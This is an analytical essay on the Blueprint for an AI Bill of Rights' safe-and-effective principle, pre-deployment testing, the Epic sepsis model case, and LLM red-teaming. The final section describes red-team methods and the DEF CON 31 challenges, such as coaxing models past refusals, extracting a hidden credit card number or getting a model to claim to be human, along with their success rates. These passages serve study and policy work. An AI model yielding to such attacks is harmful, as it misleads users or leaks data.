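# The "Safe and Effective Systems" Principle of the 2022 AI Bill of Rights Blueprint and the Rise of Pre-Deployment AI Testing

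## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and earlier testing practice

"Safe and Effective Systems" is the first of five principles in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy white paper on protecting the public from harm by automated systems. Under this principle, those who build or run such a system should test it before use, monitor it afterwards and let outsiders evaluate it. "Pre-deployment testing" has since also come to mean the tests that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models run before release to check for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or break into computers. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought such tests into federal policy. Whether this later practice grew out of the 2022 principle depends on what kind of document the Blueprint was and what people already meant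 by testing when it was published.

### Status and scope

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. Its director and deputy director launched the project with a magazine article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). The article proposed new rights against powerful technologies, including freedom from AI that nobody had carefully audited for accuracy and bias. Eric Lander wanted the rights to be enforceable, and TechTarget reported that he suggested enforcing them through procurement rules, new laws and litigation.

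OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, after a year of meetings and listening sessions. According to its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It changes no statute or regulation, does not require agencies or the public to comply, and creates no right that can be enforced in court. OSTP added that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including policing and intelligence work.

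The Blueprint had to rely on persuasion. In announcing it for OSTP, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer offered it as a checklist for project managers leading AI product development and as material policymakers could use in legislation. Senior officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*, with the health department, for instance, dealing with AI in health care. The five principles are safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives with a human fallback when a system fails.

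The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including voting, credit, health care and government benefits. OSTP defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage.

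So a system need not be AI at all. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint as an OSTP adviser, gave the reason in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022): a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. He also told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that what people called AI in October 2022 might change by November. (OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.)

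Read literally, the definition also covers chatbots, since they interact with people, but the drafters do not seem to have had them in mind. *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and policy implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that systems like GPT seem to be missing from the Blueprint's list of examples, and guesses that OSTP left them out on purpose. The guess may be wrong. OSTP did know about generative technology, and the harms it listed under the first principle include apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. But that example concerns a harmful application, and nearly everything in the Blueprint is likewise about what a system does to people in a particular use.

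### Testing a use and testing a model

Suppose a hospital buys software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing a dangerous infection, or an employer buys a filter that sorts job applications. Each system does one job in one setting, and its performance can be compared with that of the people who did the job before. A tester can run the hospital software on past patients' data, count the missed cases and false alarms, and assess whether the ward would do better without it. The answer may differ at another hospital because its patients, records and staff are different.

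A general-purpose model has no such single job. A developer trains it once and releases it to millions of people, who use it to write letters, fix code, summarise medical notes or plan fraud. Nobody can list all the uses in advance, so there is no single answer to whether the model works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adds that evaluators struggle to design tests that represent the conditions in which such a model will be used, and that some faults may appear only in realistic conditions, or look different there.

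In a capability evaluation, testers examine what a model can do regardless of its intended use, mainly to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The hospital has a reason to switch on the infection alert if it performs well, but a developer whose model performs well on a test of weapons knowledge has a reason to add safeguards or hold the model back. The hospital compares its software with existing clinical practice, whereas a capability evaluator may compare people who have the model with people who do not. The difference between the two groups is called uplift.

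Red-teaming is a structured, usually adversarial effort to find flaws, harmful outputs or openings for misuse. A team can use it to test whether applicants can trick a hiring filter with hidden keywords, or whether a cleverly worded request can get past a general-purpose model's refusals. A red team can prove that a flaw exists, but its failure to find one is much weaker evidence that there are none, because other people with more time might have found one. Red-teaming and capability evaluation are independent only when the evaluators did not build the system and do not answer to those who did.

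"Deployment" is also ambiguous. For the hospital, it means the day the ward starts using the software, while for a model's developer it usually means the day of release. One release can lead to thousands of later deployments. Tests before release provide little evidence about a triage tool that a hospital builds on the model a year later. Even a careful trial of that tool would not show whether the underlying model could help a novice grow a pathogen.

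### Testing practice before 2022

OSTP wrote that the Blueprint's expectations "often mirror existing practices", including pre-deployment testing, but it meant the expectations to go further than those practices.

On the day of the release, Venkatasubramanian used medicines as his first example. He told Brown University that people need not worry that a drug is untested, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps it off the market until it has been rigorously tested. The company produces the evidence, and the FDA allows its sale only if it finds the drug safe and effective for its intended use. In a study of what AI regulation can learn from the FDA's history, the AI Now Institute (2024) cites an argument by its adviser Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. If she is right, approval keeps bad products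 off the market and also leads companies to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

Medical devices also face safety requirements, some of which already applied to AI by 2022. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) singled out the FDA's guidelines for AI in medical-device software as a policy that clearly does not take a product's performance for granted.

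OSTP used cars to argue that strong safety rules can encourage innovation, and credited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration with rigorous standards and independent evaluation. Car safety also depends heavily on what happens after a fault appears on the road. Raji and colleagues compare the agency's powers to those of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which writes mandatory standards, can require makers to certify that they meet them, and investigates products that have hurt people. Products that fail can be banned or subject to a compulsory recall. OSTP also noted that local rules require drivers to slow down near schools, however safe the car, and this further layer of regulation suits automated systems well.

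Among earlier practices, bank supervision most closely resembles the routine OSTP later recommended, though OSTP did not list it among its examples for the principle. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 and issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as those used to value a bank's holdings or measure its risks. The main risks it describes are errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. It therefore advises banks to validate each model against its design objectives and business uses. The validators should generally be staff who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it passes.

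Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts. Validators examine the model's design and the evidence for it, monitor the model in use in case customers or markets change, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. One way to make that comparison is back-testing, which checks the model's forecasts against a period that the builders did not use in development. The bank should review every model at least once a year. If errors keep exceeding the bank's limits, it should adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, and senior managers may also restrict its use.

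In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still generally places validation before first use, but it lets a bank with an urgent need start earlier if the bank puts suitable controls on the model. The guidance is meant chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks face no supervisory criticism for not complying with it, though unsafe practice can still lead to action. The regulators excluded generative AI, and "agentic" AI that carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they considered both too new and fast-changing. The best-developed routine for testing models in use therefore does not extend to general-purpose language models.

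Before the Blueprint, Executive Order 13960 had already set nine principles for AI in civilian federal agencies (Federal Register, 2020). Published in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, it required agencies to limit each application to the kinds of use it was trained for and ensure that this use was "accurate, reliable, and effective". Agencies had to test their applications regularly against the principles and be able to deactivate any that departed from their intended use. They also had to inventory their AI and, within 120 days of completing the inventory, plan how to correct or retire any applications that did not conform.

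The agency does the testing under this order, and its own designated official approves the plans. The order does not require a separate test before first use, and it exempts national security systems and AI embedded in common commercial products. Early results were limited, and Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Hendrix that the inventory of government AI had turned out "quite underwhelming".

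Researchers had meanwhile proposed lighter tools for use inside companies. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and measured performance, often separately for different groups of people. In an internal algorithmic audit, a company examines its own product, ideally before launch. Raji and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from aerospace, where engineers document how a system could fail and the effects of each failure. The company chooses both the standard and the response to a bad result, which may be only further engineering. Outsiders seldom learn the findings because no rule requires the company to disclose them and it gains little by doing so.

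"Safe and effective" is also the familiar standard in drug law, but the resemblance is best treated as a parallel, not as evidence that OSTP borrowed the phrase. Lander and Nelson had compared harmful AI with harmful pharmaceuticals, cars, children's toys and medical devices, and TechTarget reported that Lander told an audience he wanted to reward makers of "safe, effective, fair, equitable products". But they did not trace the phrase to drug law in these statements, and neither did Venkatasubramanian in his. The phrase may instead have come from Executive Order 13960, which has "effective" in the title of one principle and "safe" in the title of the next. OSTP listed that order first among its examples of the 2022 principle in practice. The parallel with drug law is also loose, since no regulator has to approve an automated system under the Blueprint.

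### The assumption that deployed systems work

Drug regulators and bank validators assume that a product may not work until someone shows that it does. Raji and colleagues argued in June 2022 that AI policy mostly assumed that products worked. They called this the functionality assumption and found it among both critics and promoters of AI. Audits of hiring tools, for example, concentrated on the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The audits rarely checked whether a tool could pick good employees, so one that chose at random could do well.

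"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws its evidence from a public repository of AI incidents that journalists had helped to compile. From more than 800 entries, it selects 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the harm came from a failure of the technology itself, and sorts them by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults. When Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid limits for disabled people, its designers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors. In Britain, a testing company's voice-recognition check for exam cheats marked 58 per cent of 58,459 English tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate the results.

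Other failures came from how systems were used or sold. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable images for almost half of their facial-recognition searches. Amazon marketed its face-matching product to police with confidence thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent. After the American Civil Liberties Union tested the product at its default setting and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95 or 99 per cent.

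There is a fairly direct case for testing whether AI products work. People will disagree about how to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but a product that does not work has few benefits to weigh. Whether a product works is also often easier to measure than whether it is fair. Existing law becomes more useful too, because a system that does not perform as its seller claims resembles any other defective product. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and buyers can invoke warranties. Product liability law is less reliable, as Raji and colleagues concede, because defective software had never led to a verdict under it. They concluded that an adequate assessment of whether a system works should be a minimum requirement for mass deployment.

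"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on 283 cases selected because they were failures, so it gives no failure rate and cannot establish its opening claim that deployed systems "often do not work." The cases do show that systems reached benefit claimants, students and suspects with faults that a competent check would have caught, and in several cases nobody seems to have checked. The paper also acknowledges that it has no exact definition of functionality. Fitness for intended use fails as a definition if the use is impossible, and a vendor's own specification may set too low a standard, which makes it hard to decide what counts as passing a test. Testing before use would not have caught every fault in the paper's taxonomy either, because some emerge only when conditions shift or users do something unplanned, and finding those takes monitoring.

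The Blueprint followed less than four months later with much the same premise. OSTP warned about relying on technology "where it has not yet been proven to work", and Venkatasubramanian summarized the first principle for Hendrix as "Technology should work." American policy as a whole did not adopt the argument. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI built for impossible tasks, was still urging regulators to make functionality a central concern.

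Raji and colleagues gave much less weight to the fear that AI might work too well. They called worries about losing control of an autonomous system extremely premature. They granted that misuse of large language models was a credible threat, but thought that people who focused on it tended to overlook the models' limits. Capability evaluation starts from the fear they discounted, and most of the testing that governments and developers took up after 2022 was of later and far stronger language models.

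## October 2022: what the safe and effective systems principle asks for

OSTP summed up the 2022 principle in one paragraph addressed to the public, which the White House posted online with several pages of detail. OSTP wrote that people should be protected from "unsafe or ineffective systems". Developers should ask affected communities and experts in the field what could go wrong. They should then test the system before deployment, look for risks and ways to reduce them, and monitor the system once it is in use. These steps should show that the system is safe and effective, judged by its intended use, how well its developers have limited unsafe outcomes (including those beyond that use), and any standards specific to the field. The result may be a decision not to deploy the system, or to withdraw it.

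Under the principle, nobody should design a system that is meant to endanger people or could foreseeably do so, and designers should guard against harm from unintended but foreseeable uses. People should also be protected from inappropriate or irrelevant use of data and from the compounded harm of its reuse. Independent evaluators should confirm that the system is safe and effective, and the results should be public "whenever possible".

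OSTP spelled out its expectations in the Blueprint's technical companion, a handbook for people who build, buy or oversee systems. A typical one begins "Systems should undergo extensive testing before deployment", which leaves open who does the testing. OSTP did expect "entities responsible for the development or use" of a system to handle oversight and reporting. For hospital software, that could mean the vendor, the hospital or both.

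### From consultation to rollback

OSTP expected organisations to consult the public at every stage from design to maintenance, especially before introducing a system or making a large change to it. It said they should speak directly to the communities most likely to be affected, and to specialists in the subject, the sector, civil rights and privacy. They should record the concerns raised and reconsider the system in light of them. Companies may need to keep pre-launch consultations confidential, and police or national security bodies may need to limit theirs.

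The expectation on testing is the most demanding. Testers should follow the field's best practices where these exist, and combine automated tests with tests by people. They should also take account of whoever operates the system or reviews its output, since an accurate prediction does little to help a patient if the nurse who receives it has learned to ignore the alarm. Test conditions should match those of deployment as closely as possible, and a new deployment under materially different conditions may need a new test. In one of OSTP's examples, AI cameras in a company's delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. A week of testing in traffic probably would have exposed this fault, which a test on an empty road would have missed.

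After testing, the system should be compared with the existing procedure, which is often people doing the job. Existing human performance is the baseline the system should meet before deployment and the minimum it should maintain for as long as it is in use. This baseline is harder to manipulate than the design objectives that bank validators used under SR 11-7, because a vendor cannot lower it by writing a modest specification. Those who decide on deployment should also be able to reject the system.

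Risk identification covers harm to people who never use the system, as well as deliberate misuse. OSTP's example is a device, meant for finding lost belongings, that stalkers used to follow their victims. A review limited to customers would have missed those victims. After release, the manufacturer added phone alerts and an occasional noise, but not every phone could receive the alerts. OSTP wanted the effort to be proportionate to the possible impact. It was unusually firm that nobody should develop or use a system whose purpose is to violate other people's safety, and that nobody should use a system that does so unintentionally until the risk can be mitigated. For a system already on the market, mitigation may mean a major modification or a rollback.

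The principle asks operators to monitor a system for as long as it is in use, because performance can fall when conditions change or someone modifies the software. Operators should keep measuring performance and harm, recalibrate or retrain where necessary, and be able to return to an earlier version that worked. People should do some of the monitoring by hand in case the automated checks are faulty. OSTP also wanted ways to test the "actual accuracy" of predictions, not just a human operator's opinion of it. For example, if a benefits office asks its investigators whether the people its software flagged were really committing fraud, investigators who trust the software will base their answers partly on that trust.

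OSTP expected an organisation to set up governance procedures before deployment and make specific people responsible for continuing assessment. These people should be senior enough to commit money, respond to an incident and order a rollback promptly, despite competing interests within the organisation. Departments whose work the system will change should help write the procedures. An independent ethics review before deployment may be appropriate "in some cases".

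### Data, evaluators' access and reports

The Blueprint says data should be relevant, of high quality and representative of the task. To show relevance, developers should have research demonstrating a causal influence on the outcome, or at least a reasonable expectation that the data will be useful. A historical connection with the outcome is not enough. Developers should also document a justification for each attribute and source. They should take particular care with the outcome that a system learns to predict, and check that the recorded label validly measures what they want to know.

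Under the principle, organisations should track data produced by another algorithm, because it can create feedback loops. OSTP cited a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it reused data from earlier arrests and predictions. Criminal justice, finance, employment and housing records need extra oversight. An organisation should reuse such records in another context only if the law authorises it, the benefits to the people affected outweigh the risks, and it has taken reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

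OSTP's list of independent evaluators includes researchers, journalists, ethics review boards, third-party auditors and inspectors general, who are the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The principle asks designers to build systems that these evaluators can examine, for instance through an application programming interface, which lets outside software send inputs to the system and collect its outputs. It also asks that evaluators receive samples of the associated data.

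OSTP set three conditions on this access:

- Evaluators should get it in good time, and to the version that is ready for deployment. Findings about an early prototype may not hold for the product.
- It should be genuine and unfiltered access to the full system, so that the owner cannot steer evaluators towards the parts that work well.
- Nobody should be able to revoke it "without reasonable and verified justification". An evaluator who can lose access after a bad report has a reason to write a kinder one.

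Together, these three conditions would also set a demanding standard for outside evaluators' access to frontier models. But OSTP made access subject to privacy, security and law, including intellectual property law. A vendor that treats its model as a trade secret could use that clause to refuse much of this access. OSTP also did not say who verifies the justification for revoking an evaluator's access.

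The reports should be in plain language and machine-readable, and those responsible should update them regularly. A full report describes the system and its place in the organisation, its goals and expected performance, and its training data, including known gaps and errors. It covers the concerns people raised in consultation and the decisions that followed, and gives the results of risk assessments, performance tests, monitoring and independent evaluations. The test results should include error rates overall and for each demographic group, and a comparison with earlier systems. Where intellectual property, law enforcement or national security rules out publication, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted the information to go to oversight bodies and to the officials who protect privacy and civil liberties.

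These expectations contain many qualifiers. Some are realistic, such as "as closely as possible", since no test can reproduce a hospital ward exactly. Others give discretion to the organisation under scrutiny. New testing "may be required" when conditions change, but OSTP did not say how large the change must be. The organisation is also usually the first to judge whether publishing its results is possible, even when it would rather not publish them.

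### A worked example: the hospital sepsis model

The first example OSTP gave under the principle was a model for predicting sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Epic Systems had built the model into its electronic patient records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's software was used by 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems. OSTP reported that an independent study had found the model worse than its designer claimed, with false alarms that caused "alert fatigue", but it left out the study's figures.

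A University of Michigan team checked a sepsis prediction model against records from the university's own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes, and the team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. They identified sepsis using criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a second definition that combined diagnostic codes with clinical signs. By these definitions, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

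The model caught 843 of those cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flagged, was 33 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, and 6,128 of those stays did not involve sepsis. A patient with an alert had a 12 per cent chance of having sepsis (the model's positive predictive value), so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives a figure of 15 for a single alert per patient, but the totals for the whole hospital stay fit eight.

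Clinicians gave timely antibiotics, meaning before onset or within three hours of it, to 60 per cent of the patients the model missed and to all but 183 of the 843 it caught. That is roughly 1,690 of the 2,552 cases, or about two-thirds, while the model flagged one-third. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because it leaves out the patients who received antibiotics they did not need. Even so, a hospital applying OSTP's human baseline would have struggled to justify the model as a substitute for clinical judgement.

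Epic had reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. AUROC is the usual overall measure for such a model. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

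An Epic spokesperson replied that the team had chosen a low alert threshold, which produced more false alarms, and that the software had helped to save thousands of lives. The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina in which the system was associated with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The objection about the threshold is weak because Epic itself recommended a setting between five and eight, a higher threshold would have missed more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The South Carolina result is more relevant because hospitals buy the software to save lives and the Michigan team did not measure whether it did, although an association does not show that the alerts caused the improvement.

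Most of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, though billing practices differ between hospitals and even departments. It had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, told the University of Michigan that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. But an alert is most useful when nobody has noticed a patient's sepsis, and a model trained this way had little chance to learn about such patients.

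Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later measured how much this mattered. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, once using every prediction up to discharge and twice excluding predictions that came too late to be useful. They counted antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate among the signs of treatment.

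| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did slightly worse than chance on predictions made before clinicians' own actions could reveal the answer. Predictions early in a stay also rest on less data, which Kamran and colleagues examined in separate analyses. The table is still a good argument for OSTP's insistence on actual accuracy, because an operator who saw high scores for patients already on antibiotics could easily have concluded that the software worked.

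The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses a recent international definition of sepsis. Its spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first version. That is a fair point about the old training data, though the Michigan critics had not relied on the new definition either.

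*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of the second version so far, covering 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new model outperformed the old one at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. When set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the new model still produced about three to seven false alerts for each true one, depending on the site. The score threshold for catching that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. This variation between sites supports new testing for each deployment more than it supports a single verdict on either version. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

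Under OSTP's expectations, the first chance to catch the fault came while Epic was developing the model from records of 2013 to 2015. A proper check of the label would have included asking whether billing codes and clinicians' orders were a sound measure of sepsis. The second chance came after the release in 2018, when each hospital could have run the model on its own past patients' records before switching on the alerts. This would have worked only if the hospital used an independent definition of sepsis, because the model might well have passed under Epic's. Monitoring offered a third chance, probably within a year, since the Michigan team needed less than eleven months of records to find the fault. Instead, independent evaluation exposed the problem in June 2021, about three years after release.

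Even that evaluation depended partly on luck. Singh chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at a health system that already had a licence for the software, and he had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools. A journalist or an outside auditor would have had no licence and no patient records. If OSTP's access conditions had applied, the evaluation would not have depended on a customer's curiosity. Testing also becomes harder once a system is in use. The four health systems in the 2026 study depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently side by side, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

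### What the principle leaves open

The human baseline is the closest thing in the principle to a passing standard, but the sepsis case shows how incomplete it is. The first model failed when judged as a replacement for clinicians, but hospitals used it alongside them. It flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics and generated 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each of those patients. Whether a hospital finds that ratio acceptable may depend on how many nurses it has. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a predictive value of 60 per cent could be a reasonable balance, five times what the Michigan team found. OSTP gave no figure and did not say how a hospital should weigh missed cases against false alarms.

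The Blueprint also did not choose a performance measure, and that choice can determine how well the same model appears to perform. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports that the second version of Epic's model has an AUROC of 0.86 when the highest score before onset represents the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. A vendor could publish only the first number and still claim to have reported its performance tests.

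OSTP reasonably wrote the expectations as a blueprint for later technical standards in particular sectors, since no single passing score could suit a sepsis alert, a jail risk score and a tenant-screening tool. But somebody then had to write those standards. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) found that practitioners still often lacked detailed guidance and that the relevant methods were buried in technical papers. It recommended standardised external tests so that buyers could compare products. Such tests would close part of the gap, but somebody would still have to decide which score is good enough.

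OSTP also named no enforcer for the principle. An organisation can send its reports to regulators, auditors, industry standards groups or the public, but none of them is responsible for reading the reports or ordering a withdrawal. Federal agencies later received guidance that built on the Blueprint, but private companies had no comparable overseer. One of OSTP's own examples is binding. A 2019 Idaho law requires proof that a pretrial risk assessment, a tool for estimating how a defendant will behave if released, is free of bias before anyone uses it in the state. Any locality that uses one must formally validate that claim. The records behind the tool must be open to public inspection, and nobody can use trade secrecy to keep evidence about it from a defendant. The law is narrower than the 2022 principle because it covers bias but not how well the tool predicts, but a defendant can rely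 on it in court.

Most of the testing expectations also assume a known use. Without one, a tester has no deployment conditions to mirror, no existing procedure to compare the system with and no human performance for it to match. The expectations on risk are broader, covering deliberate misuse, foreseeable unintended uses and people who are not users. These parts of the principle fit a general-purpose model most easily.

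OSTP's example of fake-nude apps, or "nudification" technology, shows why those parts are needed. More realistic images do greater harm, so a test of effectiveness would rate the most harmful app highest. OSTP's rule against systems meant to violate people's safety covers an app sold for this purpose. A general image generator is a harder case, because its makers may not intend this use. Protection must then come from the expectation that they foresee misuse and reduce the risk before release.

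OSTP left general-purpose language models out of its examples, although OpenAI's GPT-3 was more than two years old by then. The forum post that considered the omission deliberate argued that OSTP must have known about GPT-3 and perhaps other large models. According to the post, some senators wrote to ask about the omission, but the writer knew of no reply. The writer still considered the first principle the most useful of the five for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

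Venkatasubramanian later joined Oesterling and colleagues in trying to extend the Blueprint to generative models. They argued that developers must consider all potential downstream uses before deployment. In their view, developers should test and report on harm to users in normal conditions and on risks to society from an adversary, and could list known factual errors and the year the model's knowledge ends. This would be a large addition to the 2022 text, and no developer can fully meet the demand to consider every use. It also leaves the human baseline unsettled, since a chatbot that both drafts contracts and answers medical questions has no single group of people whose performance it should match.

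## 2023: red-teaming enters White House policy and Executive Order 14110

A chatbot has no single group of workers to match, but people can still test it by trying to make it misbehave and recording what worked. This method, called red-teaming, came from the armed forces and computer security, and developers of general-purpose models were already using it when OSTP published the Blueprint. The White House took it up in 2023. In May it explicitly linked a public red-teaming exercise to the Blueprint. In October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which cites the Blueprint in its rules for the government's own AI but not in its provisions on testing the most capable models.

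### Red-teaming before the Blueprint

A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses. In an army, it attacks its own side's plans before a real opponent does. In computer security, it tries to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces AI red-teaming to these two practices, drawing on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. It stresses that the older kinds of red team examine people and routines as well as machines. For example, a team hired to break into a bank's network might find that the software is secure but the help desk gives passwords to anyone who sounds confident. The American military's handbook for red teams has also been titled *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.

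Red teams were working on AI well before October 2022. In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government) and 11 other organisations released a catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems. Developers of language models then adopted red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six exercises, five of which companies ran on their own models: DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. DeepMind had announced Gopher in December 2021, ten months before the Blueprint. The six cases come from a search of public reports and news stories, and companies do not disclose all their methods, so the list is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

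By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the meaning of "red-teaming" had already broadened. OpenAI published a system card with the model, describing its risks and the work done to reduce them. According to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI noted in the card that people were using "red-teaming" for work that might be better described as stress-testing or boundary-testing. A stress test checks how a system performs under unusual conditions and doesn't require anyone to play an attacker.

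The most common form of AI red-teaming is now simpler than military or security red-teaming. Organisers give a group of critical thinkers access to the model and invite them to draw out bad behaviour by typing requests, adjusting each one based on the last reply. The developer then uses the results to fix the model and to test later ones. Practitioners who had done red-teaming in other fields told Singh and colleagues that this approach uses the name but leaves out much of what those fields had learned.

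Red-teaming fits parts of the 2022 principle. OSTP wanted people as well as software to do the testing, and wanted developers to look for deliberate misuse. But red-teaming had its own history, and AI developers did not need the Blueprint to discover it. Any evidence of a link between the two has to come from what the White House did next.

### The public exercise at DEF CON 31

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) for that day announced that seven developers would open their models to a public evaluation at DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas in August. Thousands of people would "explore how the models align with the principles and practices outlined in" the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary federal guidance that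 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued that January.

OSTP confirmed the challenge's link to the Blueprint after the event. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023), OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, wrote that OSTP had helped the organisers design the challenge and that the risks it covered came from the Blueprint and NIST's framework. The organisers later called the exercise an "operationalization" of the Blueprint and thanked OSTP for sponsoring it, in a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

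The same fact sheet said that companies must make sure their products are safe "before they are deployed or made public". The exercise could not check whether they had, because it assessed existing systems, and much of what people tested had already been released.

AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Microsoft also took part. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops. Participants chose from 21 challenges without knowing whose model they were talking to. Anyone who thought an attempt had succeeded could submit the conversation to judges, who awarded points if they agreed.

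The slides for the *Generative Red Team Challenge* show how the organisers used the Blueprint. They labelled every challenge with one or more of its five principles:

| Blueprint principle | Challenges with this label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | 14 | Make the model get its sums wrong |
| Protection against algorithmic discrimination | 11 | Make the model call one group of people less valuable than others |
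| Data privacy | 4 | Extract a hidden credit card number |
| Notice and explanation | 4 | Make the model claim to be human |
| Human alternatives and fallback | 0 | None |

Two-thirds of the challenges therefore carried the label of the 2022 principle. The labelling looks rather loose, because false economic information counted under safety and effectiveness while false political information counted only under discrimination. The organisers seem to have used the Blueprint mainly as a list of harms to look for. They did not follow the rest of the principle's routine, which assumes that a system's use is known. None of the 21 challenges involved seeking help with a weapon.

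Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 attempts. The judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42 per cent. The slides give 45.39 per cent, which does not match their totals. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76 per cent for faulty maths, 61 per cent for geographic misinformation and 45 per cent for legal misinformation.

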